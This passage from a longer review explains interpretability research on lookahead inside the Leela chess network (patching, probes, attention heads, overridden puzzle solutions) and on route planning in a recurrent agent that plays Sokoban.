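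If the third move will bring a knight to a certain square, a knight head could carry information from that square to the squares the knight would attack from there. To test this, the researchers blocked all information leaving the third move's target square through the heads for that type of piece, except to the square the piece would come from. The network could then still represent the third move, but it could not use these heads to work out the move's consequences. In the example puzzle, this would mean stopping the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except to d4. However, that puzzle ends with the third move, and the researchers ran this test only on longer lines, where the third move has consequences to analyze.

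In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the same square in the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. The comparison with other pieces shows that the result depends on which piece will arrive, not only on the importance of the square.

This intervention is much broader than zeroing one weight in L12H12, because it affects dozens of heads throughout the network. Jenner and colleagues also note that the piece-movement heads probably have many simpler functions. A rook head may carry information about the current board along the same ranks and files, and the intervention would block that too.

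### Reading the third move with a probe

The probe described earlier predicted the third move's target square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a random network. The probe's design came from L12H12, which uses the same kind of formula to set its attention weights. Accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked after layer 12, which suggests that the network builds up the information as it processes the position. Sandmann and colleagues trained their own probes on the same network and similar puzzles and reached 90% accuracy.

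The random network is a fairly weak baseline, since its activations may scramble the board so that even simple facts are hard to extract. A stricter test would give the comparison probe a clear description of the board and the correct first move. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) does this for an image-generating model that plays chess by drawing its move. Probes on that model's activations predicted both the opponent's reply and the model's next move better than probes on the description. The study also excluded squares that earlier moves had used, so that a probe could not succeed just by finding the move the model was drawing. Although this result comes from a different network, it makes it more plausible that probes like those used on Leela detect more than the board and the first move.

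The probe's 92% accuracy also depends on the choice of puzzles. Each puzzle has a single predictable line, which Leela plays correctly. The figure does not measure how often Leela represents its next move in an ordinary position.

Jenner told Filan that the probe alone would not have justified any claims about how the network works. Removing the probe's direction from the activations often hurt Leela's play, but other changes to the activations could do similar damage. The researchers also had no results showing that adding such a direction made Leela choose a different move.

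Only the probe clearly concerns future moves. Patching and ablation show that Leela depends on particular squares and connections, but they don't show that these matter because they represent a future move. That inference is still reasonable, because the separate experiments point to the same square and roughly the same layers.

### Lookahead or a very detailed pattern?

A commenter on Jenner and colleagues' online post presenting the paper argued that these methods cannot distinguish lookahead from the recognition of multi-move patterns. Using the same knight puzzle, the commenter suggested that a network could learn a reactive rule for the knight move, like the one described earlier, and then add exceptions, such as positions where a black knight on g2 guards h4 or a black bishop can return to h6 and block the check.

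Such a network would also need information about whether h4 was available to the rook. Patching h4 would remove it and damage the network's choice of move, as it does in Leela. The commenter distinguishes lookahead by its ability to work on unfamiliar positions. A network that computed the moves and evaluated the resulting position could find a kind of checkmate that never appeared in its training.

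The choice of altered boards somewhat strengthens this objection. Jenner and colleagues selected changes that spoil the winning move for non-obvious reasons, and many of these probably work by spoiling the follow-up. Any network that responds correctly to such a change must represent it somewhere, and the third move's target square is a natural place.

Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary between the two. A network might learn a rule for one exact set of squares, then for the mirror image, then for rook checkmates on any file, and eventually for blocked attacks of every kind. Jenner guessed that Leela falls somewhere in the middle of this range, and pointed to the attention heads as mechanisms that work in many different positions.

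The findings about attention heads make it less likely that Leela relies on a large collection of unrelated rules. L12H12 makes the same kind of connection in puzzles with different pieces and squares, and one probe can predict the third move in thousands of positions. But Leela could still be using many pattern recognizers that share parts, such as a head that collects information from whichever squares matter to the current tactic. The experiments don't show that Leela could handle a tactic unlike any in its training.

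The commenter suggested testing this by training a network to predict both the best move and whether a position leads to a forced checkmate, but leaving one tactic out of the checkmate training. A network that looks ahead should still predict checkmates that use that tactic, because it has learned the moves that lead there and can assess the final position. Jenner expected a network to pass if the missing tactic was very narrow and was less sure about broad ones. Success would also be more likely if the two predictions shared most of their computation, so the result might be open to interpretation.

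Whether Leela looks ahead therefore depends partly on how strictly one defines the term. There is strong evidence that, in many of these puzzles, Leela represents a specific future move and uses that information to choose its current move, but much weaker evidence that it does so with a general procedure.

### How far the finding extends

The puzzles are a small selection from an already unusually tactical collection. In the online post, Jenner wrote that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions. Talking to Filan, Jenner guessed that some lookahead probably happens all the time, but that simpler heuristics are often enough to choose the move. The experiments do not measure how much of Leela's overall strength depends on lookahead.

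The filtering also raised the share of puzzles with sacrifices. The first and second moves have the same target square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, usually because the solver gives up a piece and the opponent takes it. The weak network probably misses sacrifices more often than other moves, so the filter keeps more of them.

The evidence is weaker in the remaining 17% of puzzles (roughly 3,800), where Jenner and colleagues found generally smaller effects but mostly similar patterns. The exception was L12H12, where zeroing the single weight from the third move's target to the first move's had less effect than zeroing the other 4,095. The head may do something different in these positions, or it may specialize in sacrifices.

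When the first and second moves both end on g6, information sent there could be about Black's capture instead of White's knight. The researchers checked this using the puzzles where the two moves have different target squares. In those puzzles, the second move's target square was not important, and sending information there through L12H12 mattered even less than sending it to the first move's target. This supports their view that information from the third move helps the network choose the first.

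All the main experiments follow a single line of play, so they cannot show that Leela searches. The researchers also briefly tested a few positions in which either of two first moves would start a winning sequence. Jenner told Filan that the value output stayed high when they interfered with one of the moves, but that the network no longer evaluated the position as won when they interfered with both. This would be expected if Leela had represented that either move was enough, but the researchers never tested it systematically or published the result. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later reported evidence of lookahead along alternative lines and up to seven moves deep.

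The largest gap is that the experiments do not show how the network finds the rook's move to h4. They only locate information about that move and identify one route by which it reaches g6. Jenner described two possibilities to Filan. Leela might start from a desirable checkmate and look for a move that prepares it, or it might start from possible first moves and work out a good follow-up for each. It is also unclear how L12H12 picks out the right square. Leela's attention weights depend partly on an extra component that takes in the whole board, which the paper does not analyze.

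Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, followed more of the computation in BT4, a larger and stronger Leela network. They used transcoders to break the MLP blocks into features and a similar method for attention. In one position, White's queen could give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7, supported by a bishop on d3. They found features that carried information about the bishop's control of h7 from d3 to h7. Another feature marked squares that an enemy rook defended. When they copied that feature's activation onto h7, as if the rook guarded the pawn, the probability of the checkmating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%.

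This case study shows in some detail how a network can combine information about attack and defense on the square where a piece will land. In another position, Lin and colleagues found the kind of lookahead that Jenner and colleagues had reported, and they traced more of the steps behind it. Each case study covers a single position, and its features only approximate the network's computation. Together they do not explain Leela's play in general. A general explanation would also have to account for the thousands of puzzles in which Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's last layers override a correct solution.

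## How far Leela looks and when the result is overruled

Counting both players' moves, Jenner and colleagues tested for lookahead only as far as the third move of a line, which is the solver's second. Cruz ran the same kinds of test (patching, probing and ablation) on the fifth and seventh moves, which are the solver's third and fourth.

Leela's behavior depended on which moves in a line land on the same square. Cruz therefore labeled each puzzle by numbering the squares where pieces land, in order of first appearance. The knight puzzle described earlier is a 112 puzzle, because the knight and the pawn that takes it both land on g6 and the rook lands on h4. In a 123 puzzle, the three moves land on three different squares.

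### Longer lines

For five-move lines, Cruz used the puzzles Jenner and colleagues selected. Patching the fifth move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct first move in most types of puzzle, but the size of the effect varied greatly. It was large in 11223 puzzles, where the opponent takes the solver's piece twice in a row before the fifth move, but there was hardly any effect in 11233 puzzles, where the fifth move captures the piece the opponent has just moved.

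The third move shows the same ordering. Patching its target square matters most in 112 puzzles, less in 123 puzzles and least in 122 puzzles. The ordering holds only loosely for the seventh move. Cruz suggests that Leela uses similar mechanisms at different depths, and the shared ordering is fairly good evidence for this, since we wouldn't particularly expect unrelated rules for each depth to produce it. There are exceptions. In 12334 puzzles, for example, the attention head L12H12 mainly carries information from the third move, although the pattern predicts the fifth.

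The evidence for the seventh move is weak. Patching its target square had a small effect, and a probe predicted the square only slightly better than a probe on a random network. The filter for the roughly 2,200 puzzles in this test was also looser, checking Leela's probabilities only for the first three moves. In some puzzles, Leela may have given a different continuation a higher probability, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Seven moves is best read as the approximate limit of detectable lookahead in positions chosen to reveal it.

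Different attention heads matter in different positions. L12H12 stands out in type 112 puzzles, but no single head has much effect in types 122 or 123. Some five-move puzzles depend more on another head, L12H17. L12H12 has more effect when the line ends in checkmate, and L12H17 when it does not. Leela therefore seems to have several specialized routes for information about future moves. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot show whether this is planning or elaborate pattern matching.

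Probes could also read the opponent's moves from the activations quite accurately, even though patching the squares of those moves had little effect. Leela thus has some information about the opponent's replies, but researchers have not found out how it uses that information.

### Two lines of play at once

A network that searches must compare several continuations, so Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela had two serious options. Leela had to give each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and then give at least 70% to each of the next two moves in both lines. The two lines, A and B, also had to use different squares for the solver's moves, and the correct line could not end in checkmate. Only 609 of more than four million puzzles met all the conditions, and the puzzle types the paper reports on contain 36 to 111 puzzles each.

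Patching the target square of line B's first move made Leela more likely to choose line A, and vice versa. This is expected, because a move's score depends directly on the vector at its target square. More interestingly, patching the target square of line B's third move often had the same effect.

This could happen without any interaction between the two lines inside the network. When only two moves have a real chance, the softmax makes the log odds of the first one approximately:

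log odds(A) ≈ score(A) − score(B)

Anything that lowers B's score therefore raises A's log odds. If a patch lowers B's score by 0.5, A's probability rises from 50% to about 62%, even if the network computed the two scores separately. The ablations suggest that it mostly did, since L12H12 carried information from each line's third move to the same line's first move, and little passed between the lines.

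These results meet part of the definition of search. Leela represents two continuations, each one influences the score of its own first move, and the softmax ranks the scores. But the experiments do not show that Leela found the continuations by trying out moves, or that it evaluated their final positions. The information on a third-move square might only indicate that a strong follow-up is available there. Cruz also chose positions in which Leela split its probability between two moves, so the results do not show how often it compares alternatives.

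Jenner told Filan that the researchers would ideally have found a clear search tree but settled for a much broader definition of lookahead. In their informal trials with two winning moves, the value output behaved like a maximum over the two lines, which is how a search combines a player's options. Cruz's experiment does not test this further because it measured the choice of move, not the value output.

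Cruz also built a few positions by hand in which two first moves each force checkmate. In these positions, L12H12 did connect squares across the two lines. In one of them, Leela chose neither checkmate, but L12H12 still attended mainly, though weakly, to the squares of the two mating lines.

### Reading a move from every layer

Such cases suggest that Leela can represent a winning line and still play something else. Sandmann and colleagues investigated this with the logit lens, a method for reading a network's provisional answer partway through a forward pass. They took the activations on all 64 squares after a given layer, left out everything that later attention heads and MLPs would have added, and sent the result to the part of the network that scores moves:

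policy after layer ℓ = PolicyHead(Rescale(h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ stands for the activations after layer ℓ, and Rescale for the rescaling steps of the remaining layers, which the researchers kept. The method has no trained parts. Some other versions of the lens are trained to reproduce the network's final output, so they would tend to hide any disagreement between that output and the earlier layers.

Leela never acts on these provisional policies, so Sandmann and colleagues tested whether they were meaningful by having the policies from different layers play chess against each other. Of the layers, numbered 0 to 14, the policy after layer 0 was rated 609. Ratings rose to 1,030 after layer 8, 1,117 after layer 11 and 1,670 after layer 13, and the full network reached 2,268. Most of the improvement comes in the last three layers, around the point where L12H12 brings information about future moves to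 the square of the current move.

The provisional moves are also sensible chess moves. In one puzzle that Leela solves with a knight sacrifice, the early layers mostly favored captures. A queen check ranked first after layers 9 and 10, and a rook move that prepares an attack ranked first after layer 12. The knight sacrifice ranked first again after layer 13 and had a probability of 87.5% in the final output.

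### Forgotten puzzles

In other puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call forgotten puzzles, the correct move is Leela's top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They collected these puzzles with the filters that Jenner and colleagues had used to find positions likely to need lookahead, except that Leela had to get the first move wrong. Leela also had to give each of the solver's later moves more than 50% probability when shown the position before it, which shows that Leela recognizes the winning line once it is already on it.

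They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones. The two sets compare as follows:

| | Forgotten | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy of a probe for the third move | 79% | 90% |
| Probability of the correct move after layer 13 (median) | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Probability of the correct move in the final output (median) | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Predicted chance of winning, before the correct move (mean) | 21.6% | 63.0% |
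| Predicted chance of winning, after the correct move (mean) | 75.6% | 88.6% |
| Weight that the training target would give the correct move (mean) | 93.1% | 95.3% |

In one forgotten puzzle, the solver can sacrifice the queen by capturing on f1 and force checkmate on the next turn. The capture had a probability of 88% after layer 12, 31% after layer 13 and only 6% in the final output, where the top move was retreating the queen to c8. Other cases are much closer. In one, a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate had a probability of 35.99%, and the pawn move ranked above it had 36.12%.

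A correct move that leads at some layer is not in itself evidence of lookahead. In the first of these puzzles, the queen's capture already had 46% after layer 0, before the network could have worked out much about future moves. Early layers favor captures in general, and 77.9% of the correct moves in forgotten puzzles are captures, so an early layer can be right simply because the winning move is a capture.

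### Whether the lookahead still works

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the 2024 experiments on the forgotten puzzles to find out whether lookahead contributes to these intermediate solutions. They also repeated them on solved puzzles and got results similar to the original ones. The replication is only partly independent because it used the original code and the same weak network. But it gave Leela its normal game history, which Jenner and colleagues had removed, so the 2024 findings do not depend on that removal.

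The forgotten puzzles showed the same pattern with somewhat smaller effects. The third move's target square mattered most in the middle and late layers, and its influence faded after layer 11 as the first move's target square became more important. In 85.9% of the patched puzzles, the third move's square had a larger effect than 95% of random squares. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, which is lower than for solved puzzles. Probes on a random network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap may come from the positions themselves.

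Setting the single attention weight in L12H12 to zero also lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the forgotten puzzles, as it had in the original study. In the puzzle with the queen sacrifice on f1, doing so cut the move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

A more direct test used 2,068 puzzles in which patching had indicated lookahead and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. Zeroing the one weight removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when the researchers zeroed the head's other 4,095 weights together. When they zeroed the one weight and also cut the matching connection in a second head, L13H3, the correct move lost first place in 44.4%.

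These are lower bounds, because information about the third move can also travel by other routes. But in more than half of these puzzles, the correct move stayed ahead even with both connections cut, and it is unclear from the experiment whether other lookahead routes or simpler heuristics kept it there. There is good evidence that lookahead is active in most forgotten puzzles and that the intermediate solution depends on it in a substantial share of them, but the evidence does not show that lookahead produced every solution the network later dropped.

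Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value output predicted a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move Leela preferred. But this comparison takes two extra forward passes, and someone has to make the moves first. On the puzzle position itself, the value output gives an average winning chance of only 21.6%. In the puzzle with the sacrifice on f1, it gives a 1.4% chance of winning before the queen's capture and 99.8% after it.

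So in the pass where Leela chooses its move, neither its move probabilities nor its value estimate shows that it is winning. Sandmann and colleagues point out that these two outputs are consistent: the value before the move is close to the average of the values after each possible move, weighted by the probability Leela gives that move. A low probability for the winning move therefore goes with a low value. Leela's activations contain a good deal of information about the winning line in these puzzles, but neither output makes full use of it, so it would be too strong to say that Leela knows the answer and hides it.

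### A preference for cautious moves

In the forgotten set, 87.3% of the solutions that Leela drops involve a sacrifice and 76.9% begin with a check, while 68.3% of its replacements are quiet moves, neither captures nor checks. Sandmann and colleagues suggested that the network has learned "safety priors", or general preferences for cautious play, and that these outweigh the tactical solution in the last layers.

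To measure such preferences, they used formulas from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine whose programmers wrote separate scores for features such as the safety of each king and the threats each side is making. For a feature c, they calculated how much the moves favored after layer ℓ would change its score:

preference(c, ℓ) = Σ p_ℓ(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)]

The sum runs over all legal moves m, and p_ℓ(m) is the probability of move m after layer ℓ. Across 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the early and middle layers favored moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers shifted toward moves that protect Leela's king and reduce the opponent's threats.

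They then steered the network to weaken or strengthen one of these preferences. The best setting, chosen on a separate collection of 10,000 puzzles, reduced the weight on the opponent's threats after layer 13. It raised the share of those puzzles solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 gained and 129 lost. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles outside that collection. Steering in random directions helped far less.

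Puzzles reward attacking play, so steering toward aggression would probably help even if nothing had been overruled. In the collection of 10,000, the steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved, so it must do more than uncover existing solutions. The higher rate for forgotten puzzles is still consistent with the idea that many of them need only a small push.

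The direction might also simply favor captures and checks, whatever their risk. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by measuring how well each Stockfish feature separates captures and checks from other moves. Features that separated them better tended to work better for steering, but three of the four safety-related features, most of all the opponent's threats, worked better than this relationship predicted.

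Two other results suggest that the override happens at the end of the network. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still leads after the last layer's attention heads, so the final MLP must displace it. When the researchers steered at layer 2 instead, the provisional policies for the recovered puzzles stayed close to normal through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the gain arose in the final layer. The evidence that cautious preferences override the correct move is therefore fairly strong, but nobody has shown how the final MLP does this.

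### What the training asked for

Leela's training rewards agreement with a search, not success at puzzles, so the final layer's wrong answers on the forgotten puzzles might still have matched the search. Sandmann and colleagues checked by running the training search on every forgotten puzzle with its original settings. On average, the search put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, and that move had the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had appeared in training, it would have penalized the network's answers.

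The likely explanation is that such positions are rare. Training adjusts one set of weights to do well on average, and cautious play is usually better. The last layer helps far more often than it hurts. The policy after layer 13 is closer to the training target than the final policy in only 7.3% of solved puzzles, compared with 77.5% of forgotten ones. It is also about 600 rating points weaker than the full network, so removing the last layer to recover the lost sacrifices would make Leela much worse at chess.

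### From moves to mechanisms and back

A mistake or a cautious move by Leela is weak evidence that it did not look ahead. Jenner and colleagues had left out the puzzles that Leela fails, but the experiments show that Leela often represents the best line in those too. Its queen retreat in the position with the sacrifice on f1 therefore does not by itself show a lack of lookahead. Such a move can still come from missing the tactic, since Leela does not solve some puzzles at any layer.

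Finding the third move in Leela's activations and tracing its path through L12H12 is also not a reliable sign that Leela will play the winning move, since in thousands of puzzles it plays something else. Patching and ablation measure how much a mechanism adds to a move's score, but whether the move outscores its rivals also depends on everything else that contributes to the scores. Knowing that the solution is a sacrifice is not enough to predict Leela's choice either, because sacrifices are also very common among the difficult puzzles that Leela solves.

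Forgotten puzzles also appear in four other Leela networks of different sizes, although Sandmann and colleagues tested the causes in only one network. The full engine corrects most of these errors, because its search plays out the rejected move and evaluates the position that follows. It finds the correct move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when limited to 8 positions, and in 99.1% when limited to 2,048.

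## Plans inside agents that learned Sokoban by trial and error

The chess experiments locate a future move inside Leela, but they do not show how the network finds it. Researchers have learned more about a much smaller network that plays Sokoban. They can read whole routes from its activations, follow the routes as they form, and identify many of the weights that produce them.

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and floor. In the version used in this research, it has four boxes, four targets and an 8-by-8 playing area. The player moves one square at a time and can push a box by walking into it but cannot pull one, so a box in a corner stays there for good. Other mistakes are less obvious. If a target lies at the entrance to a corridor that leads to another box, pushing a box onto that target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor.

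### An agent without a model of the game

Guez and colleagues trained their agent by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. The agent earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 point for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. The training was "model-free", meaning that the agent had no simulator in which to try out moves and was not trained to predict the next board.

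The agent uses a design called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), whose memory is laid out like the board. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square, which form 32 board-sized grids called channels. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers on that square and its eight neighbors, using small tables of learned weights called kernels. The layer uses the same kernels everywhere on the board, so what the network learns about pushing a box to the right works on any square.

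The agent's three runs through these layers before each move are known as ticks:

s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, x_t), x_t), x_t)

Here x_t is the board at move t, s_t is the agent's internal state, and f is the computation performed in one tick. A feedforward network such as Leela's makes a single pass per move and keeps no state between moves. The DRC agent can apply nine layers in sequence before its first move. Its state carries over between moves, so by the fifth move the sequence is 45 layers long.

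After a billion steps of training, the DRC agent solved 99% of new levels. A large feedforward network solved 96%, and a recurrent network without a board-shaped memory solved 74%, so recurrence is neither necessary nor sufficient for good play. Guez and colleagues also made the agents stand still for up to ten "thinking steps" at the start of a level, which gave them more computation but no new information. The DRC agents then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while the network without the board-shaped memory did not improve.

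### Routes stored as arrows on the board

Bush and colleagues trained their own agent of this design and used linear probes to ask two questions about every square:

- From which direction will the agent next step onto this square, if it ever does?
- In which direction will the agent next push a box off this square, if it ever does?

Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The simplest probe reads only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square in question.

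They scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. On the second layer, the probes for box pushes scored 0.91 to 0.93 across the four directions, and those for the agent's own steps scored 0.82 to 0.83.

For comparison, Bush and colleagues trained probes on 3-by-3 patches of the board itself. These scored about 0.40 to 0.42 for box pushes, while probes on the second layer's activations for the same patches scored 0.93 to 0.94. A linear probe cannot solve a Sokoban level, so the network must have found most of the route.

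The two sets of answers, laid out over the board, form arrows that usually connect boxes to targets. The agent appears to store its plan as a map like this rather than as a list of timed moves. When Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the agent's action a fixed number of steps ahead, from one to ten, the probes did only slightly better than the same probes given the raw board.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a similar agent and found that a probe could predict over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. In chess, by contrast, the evidence of lookahead was already weak at the seventh move of a line.

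### How the routes form and change

Bush and colleagues read the arrows after successive ticks in levels they had designed to make plans easy to see. In some levels, a chain of arrows grew forward from a box, and in others it grew backward from a target until it met a box or another chain. Several chains could grow during the same tick. The researchers describe this as parallel search from both ends, which suits Sokoban because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start.

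Routes that would not work also changed. In one level, the first route took a box down through a corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box and target. Within a few ticks, the arrows switched to a longer route around the corridor. In other levels, two boxes initially had routes to the same target, and one route later switched to a different target.

In another test, the researchers added a wall across a planned route after the agent's first step, and the arrows formed a detour. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in three of the five levels shown but not in the other two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent may treat some routes as complete and stop looking for better ones.

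These examples come from handmade levels, and the researchers interpreted them by eye. Bush and colleagues found supporting evidence in a broader test of 1,000 levels. They held the agent still for five steps and read its plan after each of the 15 ticks. The plans became steadily better predictions of what the agent later did.

### Making the agent follow a different plan

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. A probe learns a direction in the activations for each answer it can give. The researchers added the direction for "never" to the squares on the short route and the direction for an arrow to the first square of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

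They did this in 200 levels where the agent itself had two routes to choose from, and in 200 where a box did. For comparison, they added directions from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length. The average success rates were:

| Layer changed | Agent's route | Untrained probe | Box's route | Untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
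| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely among untrained probes, but trained probes did better on average at every layer. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the agent's internal map also changed to the long route. The researchers had added an arrow to only one square of that route, so the network must have filled in the rest.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024, with 24,000 data points from difficult standard levels. Their attempts to change the direction of a single upcoming push worked 49.3% of the time. The attempts often failed when the new push would obviously trap a box. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked.

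Changing the agent's own planned steps worked much less often, at 7.1% on average and 20.7% by the more generous measure. Bush and colleagues had got far higher rates, but they used simple levels and made changes along the whole short route. The results from the difficult levels suggest that the plan for the boxes largely determines where the agent walks.

### What the agent does with extra time

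If the agent builds its plan one stretch at a time, longer routes should need more thinking steps. Bush and colleagues tested this by varying the corridor length in levels like the example at the start of this section, where the agent stands next to a box that it must not push onto the nearest target. With a corridor of 2 squares, the agent solved at least half the levels without any thinking steps. It needed one thinking step to solve at least half with 6 squares, two with 10 and three with 14.

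Every four additional squares therefore took one more thinking step. In the levels with the longest corridors, the decoded plan at first had the agent push the box onto the target. Meanwhile, a chain of arrows grew backward from the far end of the corridor. Once the chain reached the entrance, the plan changed and the agent moved the box out of the way.

Bush and colleagues also found that the agent began to benefit from thinking steps early in training, in the same period that its plans became readable. This correlation is weaker evidence, because many abilities improve then.

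The trained agent sometimes gains extra time on its own by walking in a small loop, usually near the start of a level. It touches no box and loses points with every step. Taufeeque and colleagues collected 13,702 of these loops and found that plans were worse than usual when a loop began. The plans' F1 score, out of 100, rose by 0.96 points per step during loops, compared with 0.60 during other steps at the same stage of a level.

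The researchers then gave the agent six thinking steps at the start, which removed about 75% of the early loops. When they replaced a loop with the same number of idle steps, the agent made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. In those levels, the walking itself therefore mattered little, and the agent seems to have benefited from the extra computation. Some loops are probably accidents, but training appears to have favored most of them because losing a few points is better than making the level unsolvable.

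### The weights that build a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan without probes. They inspected all 96 of the network's channels, 32 in each layer, and identified 59 as "path channels". Some stand for a single direction. For example, a box-right channel is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. Other path channels track the agent's own movements or combine several directions.

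To check these labels, they erased what selected channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute those channels from its latest input. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing it to the 37 other channels lowered the share by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels. Most of the plan the agent carries between moves is therefore in the path channels.

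Since the channels correspond to directions, the kernels between them show how the plan grows. Leaving out the network's gates and the differences between layers, the update for the box-right channel is roughly:

right(r, c) ← start + S·right(r, c) + F·right(r, c−1) + B·right(r, c+1) + T·down(r−1, c) − I·down(r, c) − stop

The row r counts down from the top of the board and the column c counts from the left. The terms work as follows:

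- **start** activates squares next to boxes and targets, where routes begin and end.
- **S** keeps an existing arrow active.
- **F** extends a route forward. A box pushed right from the square on the left lands here, so the next push can also go right.
- **B** extends a route backward. If a box must leave the square on the right, it may first have to come through here.
- **T** makes a turn. A box pushed down from the square above lands here and can then go right.
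- **I** weakens this arrow if a different arrow is active on the same square.
- **stop** is a negative signal from walls, targets and other obstacles.

The forward and backward kernels encode where a box ends up after a push. The network has thus learned part of a model of the game without being explicitly trained to. The kernels for turns have smaller weights than those for straight lines, so routes tend to continue straight until something blocks them.

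### One board, step by step

Taufeeque and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a board where a box has two equally good routes to its target. In the version below, the box starts at row 1, column 1, and the target is at row 4, column 4. Open floor surrounds the box, so the agent can get behind it.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | box: ↓ or → | → | → | ↓ |
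| Row 2 | ↓ | | | ↓ |
| Row 3 | ↓ | | | ↓ |
| Row 4 | → | → | → | target |

At first, the start signals activate both "down" and "right" on the box's square. They also activate the two possible last pushes, "down" just above the target and "right" just to its left.

The forward kernels then copy "down" from the box's square to rows 2 and 3 of column 1. At the same time, the backward kernels copy "right" from column 3 of the bottom row to columns 2 and 1. The two chains meet in the bottom left corner, where the turn kernels join them. The other route forms the same way along the top row and down column 4. Without the stop signal, the chains would continue into the target's square and beyond.

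Both routes now reach the box, but the agent can push it in only one direction. The two arrows on the box's square inhibit each other, and in this network "down" reinforces itself slightly more than "right". Some made-up weights show how a small advantage can settle the matter:

new down = 1.2 × down − 0.4 × right

new right = 1.1 × right − 0.4 × down

If down and right both start at 1, the first update gives 0.80 for down and 0.70 for right. The second gives 0.68 and 0.45, the third gives 0.64 and 0.22, and the fourth gives 0.67 and just below zero. In the real network, down won by the end of the second step. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active on a board of this kind.

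The network must still turn the box's route into moves for the agent. The agent has to stand above the box to push it down, so an agent-down channel copies the box-down arrows, shifted up by one square. Similar kernels extend a path from the agent to that position. A last group of channels picks out the arrow on the agent's square, and that arrow determines its next move. When the researchers edited these channels to indicate a different move, the agent made that move about 99% of the time.

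### Dead ends and longer routes

Suppose there is a wall in column 1 at row 3. The chain going down from the box runs into it, and the wall's square takes a negative value in the box-down channel. The kernels that spread positive values along a route also spread negative ones, so the negative value moves back up the column and weakens "down" on the box's square. "Right" is then stronger than "down", so the network chooses the other route.

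Taufeeque and colleagues observed this kind of backtracking on a 20-by-20 board. A chain growing backward from the target hit a wall and faded, and then another branch grew and joined the box's route. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the first chain survived and the plan ran through the wall.

The researchers repeated the test in 512 levels, choosing moments when part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold plans more than about ten steps ahead, and in 48.9% of cases for channels that hold nearer plans. The second figure may be lower because negative values have other uses in the nearer channels, including the competition between arrows.

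The agent usually chooses the shorter of two routes, even though the researchers found nothing in the path channels that measures a route's length. Chains grow a limited distance per tick, so a shorter route normally connects first and then suppresses the other. To test this explanation, the researchers started the network with two partly built routes of 13 and 7 squares. When each was two squares from completion, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left to build and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one.

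The researchers also used the account to fix a failure. The agent had trained only on small boards, and on larger ones its arrows faded before they reached their destination. It solved zigzag levels only up to 15 by 15 squares. After the researchers multiplied by 1.2 the weights that maintain and extend the plan, the agent solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. Larger multipliers could make the plan chaotic.

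### What the account leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their reverse-engineering of the agent as partial. They could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They also cannot explain when the agent switches from one box to another, which matters because the order of pushes can decide whether a level is solvable. Sometimes moving the agent by one square changes its plan for no apparent reason.

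Negative values at walls explain why the network drops a blocked route. Bush and colleagues also saw it drop routes because the agent could not get behind the box or because another box needed the same target, and negative values at walls alone do not explain those cases.

The researchers also differ on whether the agent searches. Bush and colleagues think it does, because they saw it form, reject and replace routes. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. They could not find a stored value for each plan, and the benefit from thinking steps did not track how much work a standard search program needed.

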